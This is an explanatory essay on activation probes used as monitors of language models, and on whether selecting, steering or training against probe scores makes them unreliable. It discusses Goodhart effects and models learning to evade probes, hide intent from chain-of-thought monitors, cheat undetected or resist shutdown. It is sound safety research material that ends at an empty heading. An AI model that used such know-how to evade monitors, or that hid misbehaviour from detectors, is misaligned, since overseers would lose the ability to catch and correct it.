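# Does optimizing a model's outputs against a probe destroy the probe's value as a monitor?

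## What a probe measures and how its score is used

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and predicts some property of the text the model is reading or writing, such as whether an answer is wrong. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a neural network carries. AI developers now also use them as monitors, meaning detectors whose scores are used to flag outputs for attention. Some developers have since used the scores to pick the best of several answers, guide a model towards better-scoring text while it writes, or reward good scores in training. Optimizing against a score in these ways may make it less informative, and it is not obvious in advance how much less, or whether the loss matters.

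### Activations, and the classifiers fitted to them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces roughly the size of a short word. Each layer of the model produces a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, and the model turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. Activations carry a good deal of information about the text, although nobody designed the individual numbers to mean anything. A weighted sum of the numbers is often enough to recover that information.

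A linear probe is such a weighted sum. Let h be the activation vector at one layer for one token. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. Its raw score is w·h + b, and a sigmoid function squeezes that score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To fit the probe, a researcher collects texts, labels each one (say 1 for wrong and 0 for right), runs them through the model and records the activations. An optimizer then adjusts w and b to make p high for the wrong texts and low for the right ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual penalty is −log p for a wrong text and −log(1 − p) for a right one, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than an uncertain one.

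In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes of this kind to catch invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They had several models answer thousands of fact-seeking prompts. A stronger model with web search then marked each named entity as supported or unsupported, and every token inherited the label of its entity. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way up the model, and an entity's score is the highest p among its tokens. A probe learns to predict its training labels, including any mistakes in them. When the researchers planted known errors in encyclopedia passages to test the labelling pipeline, it caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

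Most tokens in a long text have little bearing on the property being measured, so a plain average over all tokens can obscure the few that are relevant. Attention-based probes therefore learn a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts towards the final score.

### Why developers like probes as monitors

The obvious alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every exchange. This is expensive, and can double the total cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

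*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. It measures performance by a weighted error rate over nine test sets, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. The attention-based probe selected in the study had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Flash brought the error below that of the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The design of the probe made a large difference, as a linear probe that averaged over all tokens had an error of 6.18%. The findings informed probes that now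 run in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Anthropic that also uses a linear probe. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier. The system needs about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's baseline classifier and flags 0.05% of traffic. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the Gemini probes, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. Probes that check a model's own answers for errors also save computation, but the accuracy figures don't apply to them because they come from a different task.

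### Measures of a monitor's value

Papers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.87 at detecting invented entities in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, while the best measure based on the model's own uncertainty reached 0.71.

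A probe's AUROC can change a great deal depending on the texts used to test it. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical statements. The AUROC averaged 0.775 on new questions from the same examination collection and fell by 0.21, to barely above chance, on a second collection. Probes may also rely partly on superficial cues. In experiments on sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance reported in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, deleting the passages that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

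A monitor also needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that trigger the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger it. Precision is the share of alarms that are triggered by wrong outputs. With the threshold set to give a false-positive rate of 10%, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had a recall of about 65%. The table applies these two rates to two hypothetical batches of 1,000 entities each.

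| | 200 in 1,000 invented | 40 in 1,000 invented |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, flagged | 130 | 26 |
| Invented, missed | 70 | 14 |
| Genuine, flagged | 80 | 96 |
| Genuine, passed | 720 | 864 |
| Precision | 130 of 210 (62%) | 26 of 122 (21%) |

The probe is equally good in both columns. Recall and the false-positive rate are the same, and the AUROC would be too, since none of them depends on how common errors are. Precision does. If π is the share of wrong outputs, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

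precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

and it falls as π falls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give a starker case, with detectors that read records of tool calls instead of activations. At an AUROC of 0.879 and with 2% of cases positive, precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The arithmetic has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses a probe to improve outputs. Success moves the monitor from the left column of the table towards the right one, so its alarms become less trustworthy even if nothing at all has happened to the probe.

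A probe with a high AUROC can still catch nothing when used as an alarm. Suppose 8% of right answers score above every wrong answer and the other 92% score below every wrong answer. The AUROC is then 0.92. But a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% must fall among the scores of that top 8%, above all the wrong answers, so recall is zero. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold chosen for 5% false alarms. Gao considers 38 cases too few to judge that monitor, which seems right, but the general point does not depend on that sample.

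The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per task. If a monitor scores ten attempts at each task and has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, it will flag about 40% of harmless tasks at least once. For reasons like these, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) replaces ordinary AUROC with a variant that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

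A probe is calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 80% of the outputs it gives a 0.8 chance of being wrong are wrong. Mishra and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. The average gap was 0.341 for raw scores and 0.135 after a standard rescaling, while the customary limit for calling a classifier well calibrated is 0.05. AUROC could not have revealed this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so each probe's calibration needs a separate test. By contrast, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports strong calibration from linear probes on models that grade answers. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues checked ranking and calibration separately before relying on their probes for training.

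### What developers do with the score

Passive monitoring doesn't change the model or its outputs. A person or a second system reviews the outputs that the probe flags. The monitored outputs come from the base distribution, meaning the outputs a model produces before anyone uses the probe's score to select outputs or to steer or train the model. Researchers usually measure a probe's AUROC and recall on such outputs.

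Filtering means discarding outputs whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Obeso and colleagues tried a version of it on a benchmark of short factual questions, where the system broke off and declined to answer as soon as any token scored too high. Without the filter, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised that accuracy, but a worthwhile reduction in hallucinations cost about half of the correct answers. Best-of-n is a related procedure: the system draws n outputs for one prompt and returns the one with the best score. Prasad and colleagues did this with up to 32 candidate corrections of a suspected error. Filtering and best-of-n change which outputs people see. The weights stay fixed, and if someone feeds a given text to the model again, the activations and the score come out as before. (The best of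 many noisy scores does tend to flatter the output it belongs to, a separate difficulty known as the winner's curse.)

Steering changes a model's activations or its choice of next token while it generates text. Editing the activations at or below the layer the probe reads can change the score directly, even if the text stays the same. The score returns to normal when the unmodified model processes the finished text. Steering through token choices changes the text, and the model computes its activations from that text as usual.

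Training changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Prasad and colleagues based the reward on probe scores, which cost roughly a ninetieth as much as using the large model with web search that had supplied their labels. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) flagged outputs whose scores crossed a threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate, and subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged output.

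A developer can also make the score part of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does. The score depends on the activations, which depend on the weights, so the developer can calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect a text's score. The gradient provides much more detailed guidance than a reward. A reward shows only that a text scored badly, while the gradient also shows how to shift the activations so that the same text would score better.

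Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have put this difference into a formula. With z(τ) for the probe's score of a text τ and π(τ) for the probability that the model writes it, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the effect of the weights on the average score into two parts. In simplified form the gradient is

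E[ z(τ) ∇log π(τ) ] + E[ ∇z(τ) ]

where E is the average over texts the model writes and ∇ the rate of change with respect to the weights. The left-hand term changes how often the model writes each text. The right-hand term changes the score of a text that stays the same. Reward training uses only the left-hand term, and a loss term that gradients pass through brings in the right-hand one.

Reward training can change the score of a fixed text as a by-product if the probe reads the model being trained, because every update to the weights can shift the activations. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, the same text always produces the same activations and the same score.

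### Better outputs, and errors the probe can still find

Whether optimization destroys a monitor's value involves two questions that need separate measurements. The first is whether the outputs improve. Answering it requires labeling a sample of the optimized outputs without the probe, for example by human grading or fact-checking, and comparing the error rate with that of the base distribution. An improved average probe score is weak evidence that the outputs are better, because the procedure directly optimizes that score.

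The other question is whether the same probe can still find the residual errors, meaning the wrong outputs that remain after optimization against the probe's score. Answering it requires labeling the optimized outputs and computing AUROC, recall, precision and calibration on those outputs alone, since figures from the base distribution are not a substitute.

A developer might halve the error rate but find that the probe hardly distinguishes the remaining errors from correct answers, because errors that the probe scored well are more likely to remain. This helps someone who wanted fewer mistakes, but someone who relied on the probe to catch rare, serious mistakes may be worse off than before.

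*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* measures behaviour and remaining detectability separately, but it tests detectability by fitting new probes to the trained model. A good result means that the information is still present in the activations and that a linear classifier can detect it. Even then, the probe a developer already uses could fail.

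## The case for keeping a monitor out of training

Objections to training on a probe's score usually start from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. If the goal is correct answers and the proxy is a probe's score, that is almost exactly the failure that worries people who rely on probes as monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms:

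- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: hard selection reaches unusual cases, where the relationship between measure and goal may no longer hold.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the measure, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

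Manheim and Garrabrant treat selection as a rule that accepts anything whose measured value reaches a threshold. Filtering works the same way. Such a rule can produce the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law, but the causal form requires someone to intervene in the system, and the adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims. Discarding low-scoring answers therefore exposes a probe to fewer kinds of failure than retraining the model that writes the answers.

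The regressional form is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is also the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayes' rule can correct for much of it, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount a high score accordingly. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can hold throughout the ordinary range and then change sharply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal form. A reward model, a network trained to score answers, may learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better. A probe that relies on superficial cues has the same weakness. The researchers did not expect their experiments to show the adversarial form, because their models were too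 weak to manipulate a scorer, and they warned against extrapolating the results to stronger models.

Goodhart's law does not imply that every measure fails when it is optimized. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal (roughly, how often the measure is wildly wrong). If huge discrepancies are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal, which they call the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimization is merely useless. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), adds a benign form. A developer therefore cannot tell from the law alone whether a particular probe will stay reliable in a particular use, and opponents of training on probes have a more specific argument.

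### Interpretability as a test set

A test set is labelled data that developers keep out of training. A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so only the test set shows how well the model handles new cases. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies this idea to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He argues that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, should be the test set for alignment, while methods such as training on human feedback are the training set. Training on human feedback might produce a model that only appears aligned. Interpretability tools, including relatively simple ones such as probes, provide independent evidence, provided that nobody has also trained the model to make its internal workings look aligned.

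Amodei argues that developers of production models should be very hesitant to train directly on what interpretability tools report, because doing so destroys the independence of the signal. He also argues that they should avoid consulting the tools too many times to adjust a single training run, since each adjustment leaks some information about the test into the training, although much more slowly than direct training does. He repeats the first point in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, saying that a developer who connects interpretability to the model has "lost it as a reliable indicator of the model state".

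Internal signals matter so much to this argument because they are the last thing a developer can check. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If training has shaped the chain of thought as well, the developer can still examine the activations. But if the developer trains on the activations too and the probe stops raising alarms, either the problem has gone away or the activations no longer show it in a form the probe can read. The developer then has nothing further inside the model to check to find out which.

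In his March 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*, whose title is the slogan for this position, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tells developers never to train on a technique they need for detecting misbehaviour. He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, published the same month, which reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" in chains of thought left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent.

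Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts pushes partly towards aligned thoughts and partly towards unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Both effects lower the detector's score, so a lower score doesn't indicate which effect is larger. OpenAI's result shows that the second can be substantial, but it concerned written reasoning. The balance may be different for a probe, which reads activations.

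### Whether any use of the score is safe

According to Mowshowitz, keeping the monitor out of the reward is the easy part, because any information from the monitor that affects a model, by whatever route, counts as optimization pressure, and the pressure accumulates. For example, if a monitor catches a model exploiting a bug in a training task, the developers might fix the bug without penalizing any text. But they can fix only the bugs they know about, so the remaining tasks may reward precisely the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI's researchers raise this possibility in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, although they had found no evidence of the effect.

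The strict view would be hard to follow fully, because a developer who learns of a problem and changes nothing gets no benefit from the monitor. The most direct way to respond is to make the monitor's score part of the loss. A less direct option is to keep the score out of the loss but pick whichever training method scores best. Less direct again is to investigate each alarm and fix its cause. The least direct is to abandon the whole approach and look for another. All of these create some pressure towards models that escape detection, but the pressure falls steeply as the response becomes less direct.

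A milder view allows developers to reject a finished model because of a detector's score, but not to use that score in training. Its defenders think discarding models that fail differs in kind from training against the detector, even though both optimize for passing it.

### The arithmetic of discarding failures

In 2025, alignment researchers discussed an argument that illustrates this difference. In it, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and an idea picked at random has a 10% chance of producing one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

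Suppose first that the developer saves the test for the end of training. If a model fails, the developer throws it away and trains a new one on another random idea, and so on until one passes. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

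odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1

Now suppose that the developer changes the training loss to penalize failing the test. The argument assumes that for any misaligned model that fails, a small change to its weights would produce a misaligned model that passes. Training can then avoid the penalty by making that change, without removing the misalignment. Almost every model ends up passing, so a pass is no longer evidence that a model is aligned.

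| Out of 1,000 models | Discard failures | Train against the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, pass | 90 | 100 |
| Misaligned, pass | 90 | 900 |
| Fail | 820 | 0 |
| Aligned share of those that pass | 50% | 10% |

The 50% figure follows mathematically from the set-up, but the 10% figure is a judgement about where gradient descent is likely to end up. Defenders of the argument present it as a judgement.

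In an everyday analogy, someone wants to give a large sum of money to a French speaker. They could stop strangers in the street and ask each to translate a sentence. The first to succeed probably speaks French. If they instead put up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, anyone who reads it can look up the translation, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

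The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that redraws are independent, each with the same 10% chance of success however many models have already failed. The second is that misaligned models that pass the test lie close to misaligned models that fail it. How realistic the second assumption is depends on what the test detects. If a probe relies on an incidental pattern in the activations, training can remove the pattern with little effect on performance. But if it relies on information that the model needs for its own computation, hiding that information may damage performance, and correcting the behaviour could be easier.

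The benefit of discarding models that fail also depends heavily on how many models are aligned and how well the testing distinguishes them from misaligned ones. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. A second test as good as the original, with independent errors, would raise the original 50% chance of alignment to 90%. The developer would then have to train about eleven models on average to find one that passed both tests, compared with between five and six for a single test.

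### Replies to the calculation

Critics doubt that the redraws are independent. Ideas for aligning AI come from a small community whose members read each other's work, and most of the ideas would produce models from similar data by similar methods, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

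The test is still informative in this case, because repeated failures are good evidence that the whole list is bad. The mistake is to ignore the failures and keep drawing ideas from it. Defenders of the calculation accept that it matters only if some ideas work and others don't, but they expect this to be true even if alignment is fairly easy.

Another reply is that real validation is nothing like a random redraw. Developers use earlier results to choose their next attempt, and they usually look for the highest score instead of accepting the first pass. This adaptive search can find models that happen to suit the quirks of the test. Defenders concede this too, but they place validation much closer to random redrawing than to gradient descent, because researchers overfit to validation data far less than models overfit to training data. A pass or fail also conveys at most one bit, far less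 than a gradient does. This makes validation safer per use, but repeated queries can still make a fixed data set unreliable, and statisticians have worked out how quickly this can happen. Amodei's second rule is therefore needed as well as the first.

The most far-reaching reply is that training is never fully independent of the test, because the ordinary training objective already correlates with it to some degree. For instance, internet text may include examples of the test, and general training in good behaviour may reward much of what the test looks for. Adding a small penalty for failing the test may also change very little. If the ordinary objective favours misaligned models that fail the test over misaligned models that pass it, by more than the size of the penalty, training will still produce models that fail, even though similar models would pass.

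On this view, the comparison should include the effect of training on the share of aligned models, which the original calculation holds at 10%. For any training method,

odds(aligned | pass, method) = odds(aligned | method) × P(pass | aligned, method) / P(pass | misaligned, method)

Training against the test may shrink the ratio on the right, but it may also raise the odds that the ratio multiplies. For example, a penalty early in training might steer a model towards honesty while the model is still too weak to pass by deception. In the original example, the ratio is 9. If training reduces it to 1, making the test worthless, training must raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to beat discarding models that fail. If the ratio falls only to 3, the share must exceed 25%. Cost can also favor training against the test, since a developer who can afford only one large training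 run cannot discard failures at all.

The arithmetic of this reply is right, so discarding is not always better than training. But to act on it, a developer has to know that the share of aligned models has gone up, and the test can't show this once training has made it unreliable. The developer then needs other evidence, which is the original reason for holding a test in reserve.

### What the two views predict for single answers

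The calculation is about whole models, whereas a probe for errors usually scores one answer at a time. On the strict view, filtering answers should do little immediate damage to the probe, because the model's weights stay fixed. The damage should come later, once developers use information from the filter to shape a model, for example by training on the filtered answers or by choosing between versions of a model based on how often the filter rejects their answers. Over many such rounds, on this view, the probe should miss a growing share of errors, even if no one rewards a probe score directly.

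The milder view predicts that filtering will improve the answers by about as much as Bayes' rule implies, and that the probe will work as well as before on fresh answers from the same model. All the errors left after filtering are ones the probe would have missed anyway. If the model is instead trained against the probe, the probe should flag fewer and fewer answers, while people checking the same answers by hand should find nearly as many mistakes as before.

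Resampling an answer each time the probe rejects one is a less certain case. A model that doesn't know a fact may get it wrong on every attempt, and then the answer that finally passes is usually a mistake the probe doesn't detect.

A developer who trains a model on a probe for factual errors can still pay people to check a sample of the model's answers against outside sources, so the probe is not the only evidence of accuracy. The argument for keeping a monitor out of training is much stronger for alignment properties that no outside check can settle, such as whether a model behaves well only because it is being observed.

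## The case for using probes in selection and training

Neel Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that developers should want as many training tools as they can get, because they have to train models for unfamiliar situations in which nobody can define good behaviour exactly. He suggests that whether a model behaves well only because someone is watching, for example, may be easier to specify through its internals than through its outputs. Nanda isn't sure that training frontier models on their internals would do more good than harm, but he thinks researchers should find out, and he worries that a taboo would stop them.

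### Every training signal is a proxy

All training optimizes some measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Human raters reward answers that look good to them, and automatic graders reward code that passes its tests. By convention, developers train freely on behaviour, avoid training on the chain of thought and mostly don't train on activations. Nanda sees no reason in principle why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on activations shouldn't. He thinks the answer depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

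The pseudonymous blogger williawa (2026) argues in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* that a reward based on outputs can't distinguish good motives from bad ones, because models with either can produce the same outputs. Wehner and Fritz (2025) similarly argue in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that training with probes can reward a good internal process as well as a good result, though they acknowledge that Goodhart's law might make a probe used this way unreliable.

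Reward models offer a partial precedent. Many consist of a language model with a linear layer on top of its final activations, which makes them similar to linear probes. A commenter on Nanda's essay observes that training against them did no obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is usually separate from the model being trained, so training can't change the activations that produce its score for a given text. Developers also didn't rely on the reward model to catch mistakes after training.

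Nanda also doubts that the interpretability tools critics want to keep out of training are worth much as monitors yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its reports on new models as experimental. He makes an exception for probes that detect misuse. Probes for factual errors also have a measurable track record, so a developer who trains on one risks losing a monitor of known value.

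### Behaviour that is expensive to check

Probes are attractive in practice because they reduce the work of checking a model's outputs. A program can check a maths answer with very little computation, but checking a long essay for invented facts means extracting each claim and looking it up. Prasad and colleagues avoided most of that work by taking their rewards from probes. They argue that a language model's internal state may reflect whether a claim is well founded even when its output can't accurately report this, and that a probe can turn this signal into a reward.

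Proponents also see an advantage in a probe's limited capacity. A large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new outputs. A small probe can only use features the model has already learned, which should leave fewer accidental loopholes. But a small probe may also be easier to evade, because a modest change in the activations is enough to change its score. The advantage therefore depends on whether training can alter the activations that the probe reads.

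The choice of behaviour probably also matters. Nanda guesses that training a model to write tidier code, or to adapt to a user's language and culture, does little damage to tools for detecting deception, but that training against cheating might do more. Critics of training on chains of thought worry about these everyday uses. A developer could make a detector unreliable by training against it to address minor product complaints, and then lack clear evidence of serious misbehaviour when it occurs.

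### The easiest path

The central argument for training on probes is based on the tendency of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, to find the easiest way to improve the score. Nanda argues that a probe has to be very robust if the model can do well only by evading it. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to evade than the intended behaviour is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement.

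To illustrate the problem, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. A developer could try to prevent this by removing the "pirate" direction from each update to the weights. That fails because using pirate slang still reduces the loss on the training text, so the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire looks for methods that leave the model an acceptable way to reduce its loss, an approach it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the calculation that produces the gradient).

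According to williawa, the easiest way for a model to satisfy a probe in reinforcement learning is usually to behave better. Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times, and an accurate probe for cheating flags 16 of the attempts. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so nearly everything that training reinforces is honest too. Reinforcement learning selects from what the model already does, and few of its attempts have quirks that mislead the probe. If 99% of the variation in score comes from real differences in honesty and 1% from such quirks, and both are equally easy to learn, honesty should spread much faster.

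This argument is convincing for the start of training, but later the outcome depends largely on how much reward undetected cheating earns. Suppose that half of 1,000 attempts are honest and the probe classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Then 475 honest attempts and 25 dishonest ones pass. Reinforcing only those would cut the rate of cheating from 50% to about 5%, although the probe would miss most of the cheating that remained. If undetected cheating also earned more reward than honest work, it would start to spread. If each update raised the odds of cheating by 10%, cheating would be as common as honest work after about 31 updates.

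williawa's post predicts a much worse result when the probe's score is part of the loss. Cheating may involve circuits all over the model, but a linear probe reads a single direction in the activations. Shifting the activations a little takes a far smaller change to the weights than unlearning the cheating does, so the probe goes quiet and the behaviour stays. Goodfire accepts that naive versions of this method fail. A commenter under Nanda's essay nevertheless suspects that reward training does wider damage. Gradients through one probe may disable only that probe, while a model that learns from rewards to think in ways the probe misses may escape other probes too.

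The easiest-path argument also suggests a different reading of OpenAI's result on chains of thought. The monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could keep cheating as long as its reasoning didn't reveal it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) discusses Josh Levy's suggestion that honest work might have been easier to learn if the monitor had covered both. Prasad and colleagues concluded that, in their own experiment, the wanted behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evasion, though they accept that more optimization might reverse this.

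Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools. He defends only designs in which the reward never directly updates the part of the system that the tool reads. His example is human compassion. The belief that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, and the feeling changes what a person wants without directly changing what the person believes. A probe on a frozen copy of a language model meets a similar condition. Byrnes concedes that the reward can still encourage deception indirectly, because if the system happens on a deceptive plan that the tool doesn't detect, the reward will make it repeat that plan more often.

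### Shallow and deep features

Training can remove an incidental pattern more easily than information the model needs, so some argue that the danger is greater when the probed feature is shallower. For example, a probe for invented names might respond to a certain hesitant phrasing, which is shallow, or to the model's internal record of how familiar a name is, which is deeper because the model uses it to decide whether to answer.

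Whether a probe stays reliable under training also depends on how strong the pressure towards the unwanted behaviour is. Avoiding shutdown helps an AI system with almost any goal, so a system that has learned to avoid it has a strong incentive to continue, and a linear probe is unlikely to stay reliable. An incidental bad habit, caught early in training, should be easier to remove. The developer therefore has to give a reason to expect the probed feature to be more robust than the misbehaviour. Few developers can, since a high AUROC doesn't reveal which feature a probe relies on.

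### Retraining the probe during training

A developer whose probe stops working halfway through training could fit a new one to the current activations. Nanda thinks doing this regularly, say every 100 steps, would probably make the training more effective, but it concerns him more than training on a fixed probe does. If a model learns to evade a fixed probe, its activations may have shifted only slightly, and a new probe fitted after training will probably still work. If the developer keeps replacing the probe, training penalizes each new form of the representation, and the model may end up with one that no probe can detect.

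A commenter objects that this position is inconsistent, because anyone who trains on a fixed probe already accepts some risk that the representation will change so that no such probe can read it. If a fresh probe can still read the representation after it changes, the commenter sees no reason to expect a greater risk in the next round, since a model that has made one simple shift will probably make another. Nanda replies that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

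The commenter and Nanda may both be right, the commenter about each round and Nanda about the whole run. If each round has an independent 2% chance of losing the representation, the chance of losing it over 50 rounds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The commenter also proposes letting gradients flow through the fitting of the probe. The probe would then follow any simple shift in the representation, so training would not reward such a shift, but the model might still learn an encoding that no linear probe can read.

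### Detectors kept in reserve

Even people who reject a general ban on training with probes accept that a developer must keep some validation measures that don't correlate with the training probe. Two measures can correlate because they share blind spots from the outset or because optimizing against one degrades both. Probes have an advantage here because a developer can make many of them. A held-out probe is one that wasn't used to select or steer the outputs it evaluates, or to train the model that produced them. The developer can fit it on different data or a different layer, and can even do so after the model's training ends. Chains of thought offer less room for this because, if training drives some of a model's thinking out of its written reasoning, no other monitor of that reasoning will find it.

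Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing, depending on how much compute they need. Tools for training have to use little compute, but a developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, and can use slow methods such as AI agents that investigate the model's internals. Goodfire describes the plan as hypothetical and admits that the tools may not be diverse enough, because the most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent information.

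Critics say the argument depends on the held-out detector, which Bronson Schoen calls the "core load bearing idea" in a comment on Nanda's essay. When a probe stops detecting a problem after training, only a detector that training hasn't compromised can show whether the problem is gone. Schoen expects AI companies to get the burden of proof backwards, using any helpful technique until someone shows that it hides misbehaviour.

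Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, and some may survive when others break. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may work, and a probe for one concept may survive training against a probe for another. He also thinks outside researchers could easily check whether a method hides misbehaviour. But a developer who replaces each broken detector with a better one is unsure every time whether the new one still works.

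### Questions that experiments can answer

People can check facts without a probe, so experiments on factual errors can resolve much of the dispute. For example, a developer who uses best-of-n needs to know whether a calibrated probe's score of 0.1 still means a 10% chance of error when the answer was chosen as the best of 32, or whether such answers are wrong much more often.

The harm from a probe's errors also depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors do limited harm in training, because rewards average over many outputs and an error with no pattern gives the model nothing to learn. A systematic error, such as scoring confident wording too highly, can teach the model to sound more confident without being more accurate. Researchers can look for such patterns by labelling the wrong answers that score well and checking what they have in common.

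When a model's outputs score better on a probe after training, the text may have changed, the model's representation of it may have changed, or both. Researchers can find out by running the same finished texts through the original and trained models. Any difference in the probe's scores comes from representation drift. If the scores match, the improvement comes from the text, which people can read and check.

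Finally, a second probe is useful only if it catches errors that the first misses. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second will catch 80% of the errors that got past the first, but if they miss the same errors, it will catch none. Most pairs presumably fall in between, and two probes trained on the same layer and the same labels are likely to miss many of the same errors.

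## How selecting on a score changes what the score means

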